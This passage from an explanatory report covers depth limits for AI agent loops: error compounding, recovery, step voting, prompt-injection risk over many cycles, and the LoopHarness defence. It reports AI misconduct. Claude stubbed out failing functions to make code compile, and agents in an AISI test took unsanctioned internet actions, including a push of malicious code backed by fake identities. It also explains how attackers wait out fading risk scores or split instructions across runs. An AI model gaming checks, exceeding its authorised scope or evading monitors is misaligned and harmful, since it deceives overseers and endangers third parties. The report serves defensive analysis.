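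In the robot experiment, however, the model wrote a complete plan in one response and the simulator then carried it out, so each run was a single iteration, not an agent loop. The model got no feedback when a grasp failed and could not correct the plan. The results therefore show how well a model plans longer sequences without feedback, and an agent that checks the table after every movement might do much better.

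The samples are also small. All eight percentages are multiples of one twenty-seventh, as they would be if each level had nine tasks attempted three times each. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe their task sets as nested, with each level containing all the tasks of the previous level plus longer ones. That can't be true if every level had nine robot tasks.

The way the starting tasks were chosen probably exaggerates the first drop in success on web and operating-system tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-5-mini had scored 100 percent in a trial run. Some of those successes would have been lucky, so scores would tend to fall on a second attempt even if the tasks stayed the same.

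### Easy tasks, hard tasks and a hazard that seems to fall

In METR's data, the hazard falls with task length. The simplest explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed, perhaps because they have understood the task or passed its hardest part, but the same curve would appear if tasks differed in difficulty and no run became less likely to fail. Hamilton leans towards the first explanation, although he warns that the data can't separate length from difficulty.

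Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a constant 0.1 percent chance of a fatal error at each step, and half are hard, with a constant 3 percent chance. An analyst who doesn't know which tasks are hard sees only the combined results.

| Steps taken | Easy runs without a fatal error | Hard runs without a fatal error | Hard runs' share of those remaining | Apparent hazard at the next step |
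|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.55% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 21.8% | 19% | 0.64% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 4.8% | 5% | 0.24% |
| 200 | 81.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.11% |

The apparent hazard falls by more than 90 percent because the hard runs fail sooner, leaving mostly easy ones. A hard run that reaches step 100 still has a 3 percent chance of a fatal error at its next step, more than ten times the rate for all surviving runs combined. Ord noted in 2025 that differences between tasks could have this effect even if every task had a constant hazard.

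METR's tasks differ in how often a model succeeds on them, even when they are of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, METR found that it passed all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, it would almost never have passed or failed all six attempts at one.

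The customer-service benchmark τ-bench shows the same thing. Khanal and colleagues cite its finding that GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of single attempts at retail tasks, but in all of eight attempts only 25 percent of the time. If every task had a 61 percent success rate, eight independent attempts would all succeed only 1.9 percent of the time. A large share of the tasks must therefore have been much easier for the model than average.

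It is unknown how much of the falling hazard this explains. A mixture of tasks and a real fall in hazard within each run can produce the same success curve, and both may be present. The low human k is ambiguous in the same way, and is harder to interpret because the human data also combine people of different ability.

The success curve therefore can't justify letting a run continue just because it has already lasted a long time. METR's horizons record whether an agent completed tasks of various lengths, not the step at which a run went wrong, and k is fitted to those outcomes. A k below 1 means that a two-hour task has less than twice the accumulated hazard of a one-hour task, but it doesn't show that the second hour of a given run is safer than the first.

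The harness also can't detect which runs are still free of a fatal error. In the example, an operator who knew that a run had reached step 100 without one could be 95 percent sure that its task was easy. In practice, the operator knows only that the loop hasn't stopped. Zhao and colleagues' coding agents often kept working long after the decisive error, so a run that is still going at step 100 may have made its fatal error at step 7.

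To find out whether the hazard falls within a run, a researcher would have to repeat the same task many times and record when each run made its first fatal error. This removes differences between tasks, but not between the approaches the agent chooses. If some approaches are riskier than others, the riskier runs will still fail first, and the hazard will again seem to fall.

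## How much deeper can a loop run if errors are corrected?

An agent that corrects four out of five errors before they ruin the run can go up to about five times as deep as one that corrects none. Voting on every step can extend a run much further, and in 2025 a small model used it to complete a million-step puzzle without a mistake. But voting only works when the task divides into small steps and the model usually gets each one right. In ordinary agent runs, errors often go uncorrected because no agent acts on the evidence of them.

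### A run that can recover

The compounding formula treats every counted error as fatal. To allow for repairs, suppose a run is always in one of three states: clean, contaminated (it contains an error that the agent could still repair) or failed. At each step:

- A clean run becomes contaminated with probability q.
- A contaminated run recovers with probability r, fails with probability b and otherwise stays contaminated.
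- A failed run stays failed.

If the run continues long enough, every error ends in recovery or failure, and the share that ends in failure is b/(b + r). New errors enter a clean run at a rate of q per step. When q is small, the long-run hazard is therefore about

h ≈ q × b / (b + r)

With q = 1 percent, b = 10 percent and r = 40 percent, one error in five becomes fatal and the hazard is 0.2 percent per step. For a 10 percent failure target, the depth limit rises from 10 steps to about 52. Recovery multiplies the limit by roughly 1 + r/b, so halving b, the rate at which errors become fatal, raises the limit as much as doubling r, the rate at which the agent repairs them.

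| Share of errors repaired | Hazard at q = 1% | Limit at δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 21 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 52 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 105 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1,053 |

Repairing half of the errors adds only 11 steps, while raising the share repaired from 90 to 99 percent adds almost 950. The web and desktop agents that Duan and colleagues studied recovered from 52 percent of their errors, which would roughly double the depth limit.

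The figure of 52 steps is an approximation. Multiplying out the transition probabilities gives 55, which is higher because the run starts clean and an error needs time to become fatal. However, some runs that reach step 55 are still contaminated, and their errors would be passed on to the user with the result. If the run must also end clean, the limit is 45 steps.

An agent that never recovers has a limit of 10 steps if the run must end clean, or 19 if the run only has to avoid the failed state. Recovery therefore multiplies the limit by 4.5 under the first standard and by about 3 under the second.

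Wang and colleagues use the same three states with illustrative values of q = 3 percent and b = 5 percent. Raising r from zero to 25 percent increases the share of runs that have not failed by step 100 from about 0.1 to about 0.6. They conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on r, but their example holds q and b fixed, and the formula gives b as much weight as r. The gain is smaller for strict targets. With their numbers and a 10 percent failure target, the limit rises only from 14 steps to 25, because even without repairs, few errors have had time to become fatal by then.

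### Errors that are harder to repair

A single recovery rate hides differences between errors. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the results of agents' tools. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91 percent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 percent. Agents must also fix the errors they flag, so repair rates may be lower still.

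Errors that the agent can never detect cap the depth limit. If q is 1 percent and one error in ten is undetectable and eventually fatal, the long-run hazard cannot fall below 0.1 percent. For a 10 percent target, the limit stays near 105 steps even if the agent repairs all the detectable errors immediately.

The depth limit also depends on how often the harness checks for errors. Suppose a test finds every error and the agent repairs it at once, but the harness runs the test only every ten steps. An error can then do damage for up to nine steps before the next test. With b at 10 percent, about 35 percent of errors become fatal before the test runs, and the limit for q = 1 percent and a 10 percent target is about 30 steps. Testing every five steps raises the limit to about 58, and testing every 20 lowers it to about 18. A perfect test at the end of a long run may come too late for a repair,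 but it can still stop the harness from delivering a bad result.

### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes MAKER, a system that tries to correct each step before the next one begins. The paper tests MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

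MAKER treats each move as a separate step:

1. The harness makes a fresh model call containing the rules, a fixed strategy, the current position and the previous move.
2. The model returns the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The harness discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The harness repeats the call until one answer leads every other by k votes. It then passes the winning position to the next step.

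A step here is one move and takes several model calls, whereas an iteration in an ordinary agent loop takes one call. Each call also starts without the earlier answers, so the model cannot condition on a long record of its own mistakes.

To find out how often the vote picks the right answer, suppose each call gives the right answer with probability p and one particular wrong answer otherwise. If the right answer wins after n wrong votes, it has received n + k votes, and that sequence of votes has probability p^(n+k) × (1 − p)^n. Swapping every right vote with a wrong one gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^n × (1 − p)^(n+k). The first sequence is always (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The right answer's overall odds of winning are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to one, which gives

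P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99.9 percent, a lead of two votes reduces the error rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million. A lead of three reduces it to about one in a billion.

A run of s steps succeeds if the right answer wins every vote, so its success probability is the expression above raised to the power s. Requiring this to be at least 1 − δ and solving for k gives

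k_min = ceiling( ln((1 − δ)^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p) )

Both results agree with the equations in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The derivation of k in its appendix starts with a reversed inequality, but the final formula is correct.

When δ is small, (1 − δ)^(−1/s) − 1 is close to δ/s, so the required lead is approximately ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)). The lead therefore grows logarithmically with the number of steps. The table shows the exact values for a 5 percent failure target.

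| Accuracy of one call (p) | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 19 | 31 | 42 |
| 90% | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 99% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 3 |

When the right answer almost always wins, a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average. That is just over three votes at 99.9 percent accuracy and k = 3, and 210 votes at 60 percent accuracy and k = 42. The total number of calls grows in proportion to s × ln(s), slightly faster than the number of steps, s.

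### The million-step run

The researchers projected the cost of a full run from each model's error rate on a sample of steps. They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, because it had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models, and they estimated that this saved thousands of dollars. A more expensive reasoning model would have raised the total even if it made no mistakes, because the harness must still call the model for every move.

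MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly with a required lead of three votes (k = 3) and a 95 percent target for success. The run took at least 3.1 million model calls. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was about one in a thousand steps, so without voting it could run only about 105 steps before its chance of failure reached 10 percent. If the rate was exactly one in a thousand and the errors were independent, requiring a lead of two votes would have given a 35 percent chance of completing the puzzle, compared with 99.9 percent for a lead of three.

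Voting after every move also costs far less than voting on long sequences of moves. If each move is correct with probability p, a call that makes m moves gets them all right with probability p^m. When m is large, almost every sample contains an error, so the harness must keep sampling. At 99 percent accuracy per move, voting on the million moves in blocks of 1,000 would cost more than ten thousand times as much as voting on single moves.

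*Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), describes a study of ten agents in which sampling several complete runs did not reliably improve results. The agents could not tell which of their attempts had solved the task.

### When voting works

MAKER needed someone to supply the decomposition. Its prompt told the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and on the turns in between to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A short conventional program could follow the same rule, as the paper acknowledges. The experiment tests whether a model can carry out a known procedure for a very long time, not whether an agent can find the steps needed to fix an unfamiliar bug.

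In a preliminary experiment, GPT-4.1-mini divided the work itself. It split multiplication problems into smaller ones, voted on the divisions and the answers, and reached about 95 percent success on pairs of six-digit numbers. These votes are easy to compare because a multiplication problem has one right answer. But two correct edits to a program may share hardly any text, so the harness would need another way to decide which edits count as the same vote. The paper suggests using a language model for this, but that model could make errors too.

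The right answer must also be more likely than any single wrong answer at every step. If the right answer has a 40 percent chance and one wrong answer has 60 percent, the right one wins 23 percent of votes at k = 3 and 2 percent at k = 10, so raising k makes the wrong answer more likely to win. High average accuracy does not prevent this, because one such step among a million can ruin the run.

Finally, the calls must not share too many errors. In two trials on the same 10,000 random steps, GPT-4.1-mini never made an error on the same step twice. But when the harness accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the full run had more steps where the first two votes were both wrong than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding those answers removed some of the excess.

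Even so, one step took 18 votes. The wrong answers got the order of the disks on a peg wrong and moved disk 13 onto disk 2. Two of them made the same illegal move but gave different resulting positions, so their votes were counted separately, which split the votes against the right answer. The paper suggests rewording the prompt between calls to make shared errors less likely.

### Evidence that agents did not use

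An ordinary agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. Wang and colleagues studied how this fails in 95 unsuccessful runs of multi-agent systems, mostly working on research questions. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on that evidence.

Usually the evidence was already in an agent's input. In 41 runs, no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

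An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses completely removed the error, though four removed part of it. Typically, an agent noticed that it was stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop. In the three-state model, the agent's next action has changed but the run is still contaminated.

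Restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state, would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had spread to the agents' shared state. A checkpoint therefore helps most when the harness also changes something before the agent tries again, for example by adding evidence that the first attempt was wrong. Restoring a checkpoint also cannot undo some effects outside the agent.

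These figures suggest that if the 95 runs were typical of an agent's failures, perfect checkpoints would prevent at most 37 percent of failures and raise the depth limit by a factor of at most about 1.6. If agents acted on all the evidence they had seen and ignored, they would avoid at most 63 percent of failures, and the limit would rise by a factor of at most about 2.7. The real gains would probably be smaller, because 34 runs had a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure.

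The annotations are uncertain. A language model, Claude, labelled the runs, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often people following the same instructions would agree with it. They did compare its results with existing human labels for 88 of the runs, and in 59 percent of these Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the step that people had marked as decisive. Claude also judged from the records alone whether a checkpoint would have worked, and nobody reran the agents to test this.

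A sample of failed runs cannot give a recovery rate. An agent that repairs 80 percent of its errors and one that repairs 20 percent will both have failed runs that contain an unrepaired error. The repairs are mostly in the runs that the sample leaves out. For example, most of the successful coding runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated had recovered from at least one error. In some of the failed runs, agents had also corrected several of the errors that earlier human annotators had marked as decisive.

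To estimate r, researchers must either follow every run that contains an error, including those that succeed, or place agents in states that already contain one. CUA-Recovery, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, takes the second approach, starting agents from 2,250 faulty desktop states. The best result for recognising the error was 44 percent.

### Checks from outside the model

A second model can check the first one's work, but it adds little if both miss the same errors. Suppose each of two checks misses 10 percent of errors. If the misses are independent, 1 percent of errors get past both. If the second check misses half of the errors the first missed, 5 percent get past both. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the second check on the errors the first misses, and giving it evidence that the working agent did not use.

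Tests and compilers can provide such evidence, because their results don't depend on the model's beliefs about its own work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that used both on a very large scale. Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, and instances of Claude translated 535,496 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. They worked in about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 instances running at once and one engineer supervising. At public prices, the model calls would have cost about $165,000. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

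The port consisted of many small loops. In most of them, one instance of Claude wrote or fixed some code, two others looked for bugs in it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the reasoning behind it. They caught errors that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have released the same memory twice.

The Rust compiler checked that the pieces of code fitted together and, outside sections marked as unsafe, ruled out several kinds of memory error. At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness grouped by file and distributed among the 64 instances. Each error became a small job with a message showing where to look, whereas the port would have failed almost immediately if each had been fatal.

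But code can compile without doing what it should. When told to make everything compile, Claude began replacing functions that produced errors with empty placeholders. So Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it.

Bun's existing tests then checked the program's behavior. They were written in TypeScript, so they could test the Zig and Rust versions in the same way. On Linux, they made almost 1.4 million individual checks. In the first full run, 972 test files had failures. Two days later, 23 were still failing, and eventually every test passed on every platform. Sumner reports that no tests were deleted or skipped.

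The finished port still had 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did. In one, Claude put a necessary operation inside a Rust check that the compiler removes from release versions, so the feature worked in debugging versions but failed for some users of the release. The team has fixed all 19. Whether the port counts as a success depends on the target, because it passed every test but didn't meet the stricter standard of introducing no new bugs.

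Sumner also corrected errors that the instances shared. Early on, several instances were working in the same folder and running version-control commands that interfered with one another's changes, so Sumner had the workflow's instructions changed to prohibit those commands. Having more instances vote would not have fixed this, because they were all following the same flawed procedure.

Willison (2026), a software developer, inspected a copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than Bun's latest public release. This gives some outside support to the claim that Anthropic had shipped the ported version, but it doesn't show how many errors the port contains.

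One successful project also cannot show how often such projects succeed. With one success in one attempt, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the probability of success is only 5 percent. Anthropic reports that its developers migrated ten code packages, including Bun, in a month. If those were the only attempts and were comparable and independent, the lower bound would still be only 74 percent. Any failed or abandoned attempts would lower it.

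## What changes when the failure is an attack or an irreversible action?

A depth limit is weak protection against attacks and irreversible actions. An attacker can keep trying until something works, and the limit usually resets with every run. It also counts reading a file and sending money as one step each, even though a payment or a sent message remains in effect if the harness restores the agent's earlier state. A budget that counts only suspicious irreversible actions and carries over between runs limits the damage more directly.

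Recovery also doesn't help when an error is irreversible. In the earlier example, repairing four out of five errors raised the depth limit from 10 steps to about 52. An agent can't repair a mistaken payment, so for such errors the limit stays at 10.

### Repeated chances for an attacker

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. It works because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

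An agent that works through a public list of bug reports all night gives an attacker a new chance with every report, whereas reading one web page gives only one. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of agent security, *LLM agents security duality*, that an agent's persistent context and repeated tool use can turn a small compromise into the failure of a whole run.

Suppose a defence lets through 5 percent of attacks, independently of one another, and the agent meets one attack per iteration. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.95^14, or 51 percent, after 14 iterations. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, use this example to show how a defence that is 95 percent effective on one task can fail in a loop. To keep the chance of a successful attack below 10 percent, the operator would have to stop the agent after two iterations.

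Wu and colleagues use "iteration" to mean something much larger than one model call. In each one, an outer program picks up new work, runs an agent on it, checks the outcome, saves what the agent learned and decides whether to continue. "Cycle" is a clearer word, since each one contains a complete agent run.

The risk depends on the number of attempts, so it grows more slowly if attacks are rare. If only one cycle in ten contains an attempt, the compromise rate is 0.5 percent per cycle, and compromise becomes more likely than not after 139 cycles. But an operator can't measure this rate by watching ordinary runs. If nobody attacked the agent during 299 clean runs, those runs support a 1 percent failure target for the agent's own mistakes but provide no evidence about attacks. Testing with a fixed set of known attacks can also underestimate the rate, because a real attacker will look for the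 inputs that work best.

### When attempts are not independent

Wu and colleagues call the constant rate "a modelling assumption" and note that it is wrong for a fixed rule, which blocks the same input every time. If an attacker submits one text 14 times to a filter that lets through 5 percent of texts, the chance of success stays at 5 percent. Submitting 14 different texts could raise it to 51 percent. In the worst case for the defender, no two attempts would ever both succeed, and the chance would be 70 percent. A 5 percent rate per attempt can therefore mean anything from 5 to 70 percent over 14 cycles.

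An attacker who adapts can exceed even the 70 percent, because the rate rises from one attempt to the next when the attacker sees which requests the defence rejects and rewords them. Material that the agent saves to its memory can also take effect whenever the agent recalls it, without further work by the attacker. Maloyan's proposition about chains of agents assumes equal rates and independence, and neither assumption holds in these cases.

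However, risk can compound even when cycles aren't independent. Wu and colleagues show that if the chance of compromise in every cycle is at least ε, whatever happened in earlier cycles, then the chance over N cycles is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N. Such a minimum may exist if the attacker can always find something new to try, but not if the attacker just repeats a blocked input.

In Wu and colleagues' own measurements, the attack success rate did not keep rising with episode length. They ran 485 attacked episodes at each of three lengths, with a defence that works only within each agent run. The attacks succeeded in 2.9 percent of 5-cycle episodes and in 6.2 percent of both 10-cycle and 20-cycle episodes. If the risk per cycle had been constant, 6.2 percent in ten cycles would have become 12 percent in twenty. In the 20-cycle episodes, every success came at the third or eighth cycle, so the risk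 seems to have come from particular points in the scripted attacks.

The set-up made a plateau more likely. The models ran without randomness, and the software reused stored responses to identical requests, so an exact retry could not produce a new result. An attacker facing a live system that samples its responses at random might do better by repeating the same request.

### Risk that builds up across runs

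Many defences keep a count of suspicious events or a risk score during a run and reset it when the next run begins, but the agent's memory and any changes to the outside world persist. If a harness halts a run at the third suspicious event, an attacker can cause two in each of 50 runs without triggering a halt. An attacker can also split a harmful instruction into pieces and get the agent to save one piece per run, so that no single message looks dangerous.

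A more capable monitor may not solve this problem. If an attack and a harmless job produce observations with the same probability distribution over the whole series of runs, the monitor must raise alarms equally often for both, because its alarms depend only on what it observes. A monitor that catches 90 percent of these attacks also raises a false alarm on 90 percent of the harmless jobs.

To tell the two apart, the monitor needs other evidence, such as a record that the operator rejected the same job last week. Keeping the same observations for longer does not help. But the condition is hard to meet because it covers everything the monitor sees, including material recalled from memory. Wu and colleagues do not claim that their divided attack meets it.

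A harness could instead carry the risk score from run to run but let it fade. Suppose the score is multiplied by γ, a number below one, after each cycle without new evidence, and the harness blocks risky actions while the score is at least θ. If the evidence first sets the score to ρ, the block ends after

k = floor( ln(ρ/θ) / ln(1/γ) ) + 1

cycles. With ρ = 0.8, θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7, the score falls to 0.56 after one cycle and 0.39 after two, so the block ends at the second cycle. Even if the score fades by only 1 percent per cycle, the block ends after 47. This waiting time doesn't depend on how long the loop runs, so an attacker who targets a loop of a thousand cycles can simply wait.

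Wu and colleagues tested this with 200 tasks at each waiting time. With the fading score, no attack succeeded after a wait of one cycle, but 97 percent succeeded after two. Their system, LoopHarness, stops the score from fading once the agent or an incoming job has broken a fixed rule. It blocked every attack after waits of one, two and four cycles. Evidence that doesn't involve a broken rule still fades, so an attacker who breaks none can still wait out the block.

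A score that never fades also lets someone who only wants to stop the agent from working do so by breaking a rule on purpose. When Wu and colleagues tried this, LoopHarness never completed all the tasks in an episode, while the defence that resets with each run completed them all in every episode. The version they tested had no procedure for clearing the score. In practice, an operator would need to give an authorised person a secure way to clear it.

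### A budget on irreversible actions

To limit damage, LoopHarness counts irreversible actions that break a written authorisation rule or come with evidence of an attack, and halts the loop when the count reaches a budget. Authorised actions without such evidence aren't counted, so an agent can send 500 approved invoices without using any of its budget.

The authorisation rule requires a valid permission, an action within the allowed scope, a source with the authority to request it and a task that covers it. A payment to an unlisted account would break the rule, but a payment to an approved supplier based on a false invoice might satisfy it, even though the operator would have refused. To catch cases like this, a separate model checks the record at the end of each cycle and halts the loop if it detects an attack.

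Under three assumptions, the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions in a session is at most

B + m − 1 + m/δ_M

- B is the budget. The loop halts when the count reaches it.
- m is the largest number of irreversible actions the agent can take in one cycle. The count may stand at B − 1 when the harness lets the agent continue, and up to m more actions may follow before the next check. The number of rule-breaking actions therefore can't exceed B + m − 1.
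- δ_M is the lowest probability with which the checking model detects a cycle that contains an unauthorised action the rules allowed. On average, at most 1/δ_M such cycles occur before the loop halts, and each contains at most m actions.

Despite the similar symbol, δ_M is a detection rate, which the operator wants to be high, and not the failure target δ.

With B = 3, m = 2 and δ_M = 50 percent, the bound is 3 + 2 − 1 + 4, or 8 actions. This bound is the same for a hundred cycles as for a million, because every unauthorised action either uses up part of the budget or risks halting the loop, which would end the attacker's opportunities. If the loop never halts and at least 5 percent of cycles contain an unauthorised action, a thousand cycles will contain at least 50 such actions on average.

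The bound limits the number of unauthorised actions, not the probability that one occurs, because the checking model checks each action after it has happened. Even with a perfect checker, a budget of one and one action per cycle, the bound is two actions, one that breaks the rules and one that satisfies them. An operator who can't accept a single wrong payment needs a person or system to approve each payment before it goes out.

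The bound also applies to only one session. If an operator starts 100 sessions, each with a new budget, the bound in the example rises from 8 to 800 actions. To prevent this, the operator could attach the budget to the thing at risk, such as a bank account, and keep counting across sessions.

Two of the three assumptions are matters of engineering. Every irreversible action must pass through a gate that counts it, with a fixed maximum per cycle, and nothing may lower the count during a session, not even restarting or restoring old memory. The third assumption is that δ_M stays above zero whatever the attacker does. If an attacker finds an action that satisfies the rules and the checker always misses, the last term has no limit.

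Wu and colleagues tested the third assumption with 18 kinds of attack designed with full knowledge of the defence. The lowest share of attempts that LoopHarness stopped was 50.8 percent, or 39.2 percent when the same model did the work and the checking. These rates don't measure δ_M directly, because they include attempts that the rules could catch, and 18 kinds of attack can't establish a minimum for all attacks. If they were true minimum detection rates, the last term would be about 2m or 2.6m. The B + m − 1 part is more reliable, because it would hold even if the attacker controlled the checking model.

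### LoopHarness in its authors' own tests

Wu and colleagues evaluated LoopHarness themselves, on simulated tasks from a public safety benchmark. They combined 200 tasks with five kinds of attack to give 1,000 attacked episodes for each defence. Each episode ran for ten cycles and was paired with an attack-free version.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Clean target tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
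| None | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Defence within each run | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| The same, with a fading risk score | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| The same, with a check of the agent's final response | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| The same, with an audit after the loop ends | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| LoopHarness | 0.1% | 96.9% |

In every row except the last, attacks succeeded almost exactly as often as the agent completed the clean task, because these attacks contained no malicious text. The agent carried out an ordinary task when it should have refused, for example because it had already done the task once. In most cases, only records from earlier cycles could reveal the problem, and the other defences didn't keep or use them.

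Each kind of attack also targeted one component of LoopHarness. When Wu and colleagues switched off the matching component, attack success rose by 96 to 97.5 percentage points. The results show that each component does what it was built to do, but they are weak evidence about attacks the designers didn't anticipate. Some of the 200 tasks came from the set used to tune the system, and the experiment used one combination of models and one random seed.

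The 485-episode experiment used tasks held out from tuning and attacks that left evidence within individual runs. LoopHarness reduced attack success to zero, but the absolute gain was much smaller because the defence within each run already held attack success to 6.2 percent.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can take harmful actions without any outsider directing it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

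Ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2 percent, included an unsanctioned action. At that rate, if runs were independent, nine runs would have a 54 percent chance of including at least one such run. The 8.2 percent can't serve as a per-step error rate, because each run has many steps.

The average also combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. At least one unsanctioned action would become more likely than not after three independent runs at Mythos 5's rate, or 24 at GPT-5.6 Sol's.

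The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Each new AISI run started with a new agent, but the material from earlier runs was still on the internet.

These figures come from tests whose conditions differed from ordinary deployment. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and set them the task of breaking into a network. Some prompts were also misconfigured, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could succeed only by going beyond the task's scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some correctly configured runs. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. An OpenAI spokesperson said the conditions "do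 not reflect ordinary use", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The risk also depended heavily on what had already happened in the run. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. An average rate per run can therefore hide a point where a harmful action is very likely, and a step count doesn't show when a run has reached it.

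Asking the agent whether an action is harmful would not have been a reliable safeguard. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often gave invalid reasons for concluding its targets were simulated, and models from other providers produced similar results. A checking model that accepted such reasons would have a low δ_M.

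A budget like Wu and colleagues' would not have worked in AISI's set-up, because the agents could act on the internet without passing through a gate that counted their actions. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and general network monitoring raised an alert on 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. AISI (2026) has since argued that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

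A budget of one unsanctioned action per run would have allowed ten such actions, even with a gate that recognised every one. A budget of one shared by all 122 runs could have halted the whole test after the first, provided no two agents acted at the same time.

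## How are limits chosen in practice, and what does stopping early cost?

Developers mostly set depth limits to stop endless loops and control spending. Popular frameworks come with a fixed default, such as 10 turns or 25 steps, whatever the task. Setting the limit too low also wastes money, because the operator pays for work that the agent never finishes. An operator can decide whether to continue a run by comparing the chance that the next step completes the task with the harm and expense that step may cause.

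### Default limits

LangGraph, a library for building agents, represents an agent as a graph. Each node does a piece of work, such as calling the model or running its tools, and the edges determine which node runs next. According to LangChain's *Graph API overview* for JavaScript, the limit applies to the number of super-steps. Nodes that run in parallel share one super-step, while nodes that run in sequence use one each. The default limit is 25.

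In an agent with one node for the model and one for its tools, each iteration with a tool request takes two super-steps, and the final reply takes one. The test-fixing run, with four model calls, would take seven super-steps. The default limit of 25 super-steps allows 13 model calls, while the coding agents that Zhao and colleagues studied averaged about 35 steps per run.

OpenAI's Agents SDK counts turns, each made up of one model call and the tool calls it requests. When one agent hands off the task to another, the same loop continues, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*, so one limit covers both agents. Tessl's *core agents*, a copy of the library's documentation, lists a default of 10 turns for version 0.6.0.

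LangChain also has an optional add-on, *ModelCallLimitMiddleware*, that counts model calls directly. A developer can use it to limit the calls in one run or in a thread, which is a conversation that may contain several runs.

| Software | What it counts | Default limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph for JavaScript (2026) | super-steps | 25 | raises an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.6.0 | turns | 10 | raises an error |
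| LangChain's call-limit add-on (2026) | model calls | none | ends the run, or raises an error if the developer prefers |

Stopping with an error can lose useful work. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi reported that when LangGraph raises its recursion-limit error, the calling program doesn't receive what the agent has produced so far. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a workaround in which the graph tracks how many steps remain, so a node can check that number and return a partial result before the limit.

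OpenAI's library lets the developer replace the error with a prepared reply. In the documentation's example, the reply says that the agent couldn't finish and asks the user for a narrower request. The reply is clearer than an error but contains none of the agent's work.

The limit that applies can differ from the one a developer sets. Under LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, one package rejects any recursion limit below 25, because a lower value would break otherwise valid runs, and uses the next configured value or the default instead. An operator who set a limit of 10 to meet a strict failure target would get at least 25. A post in *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)* quotes Python code from LangGraph that reads the default from an environment variable, a setting outside the program, so the same agent could have different limits on two servers.

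### The reasons developers give

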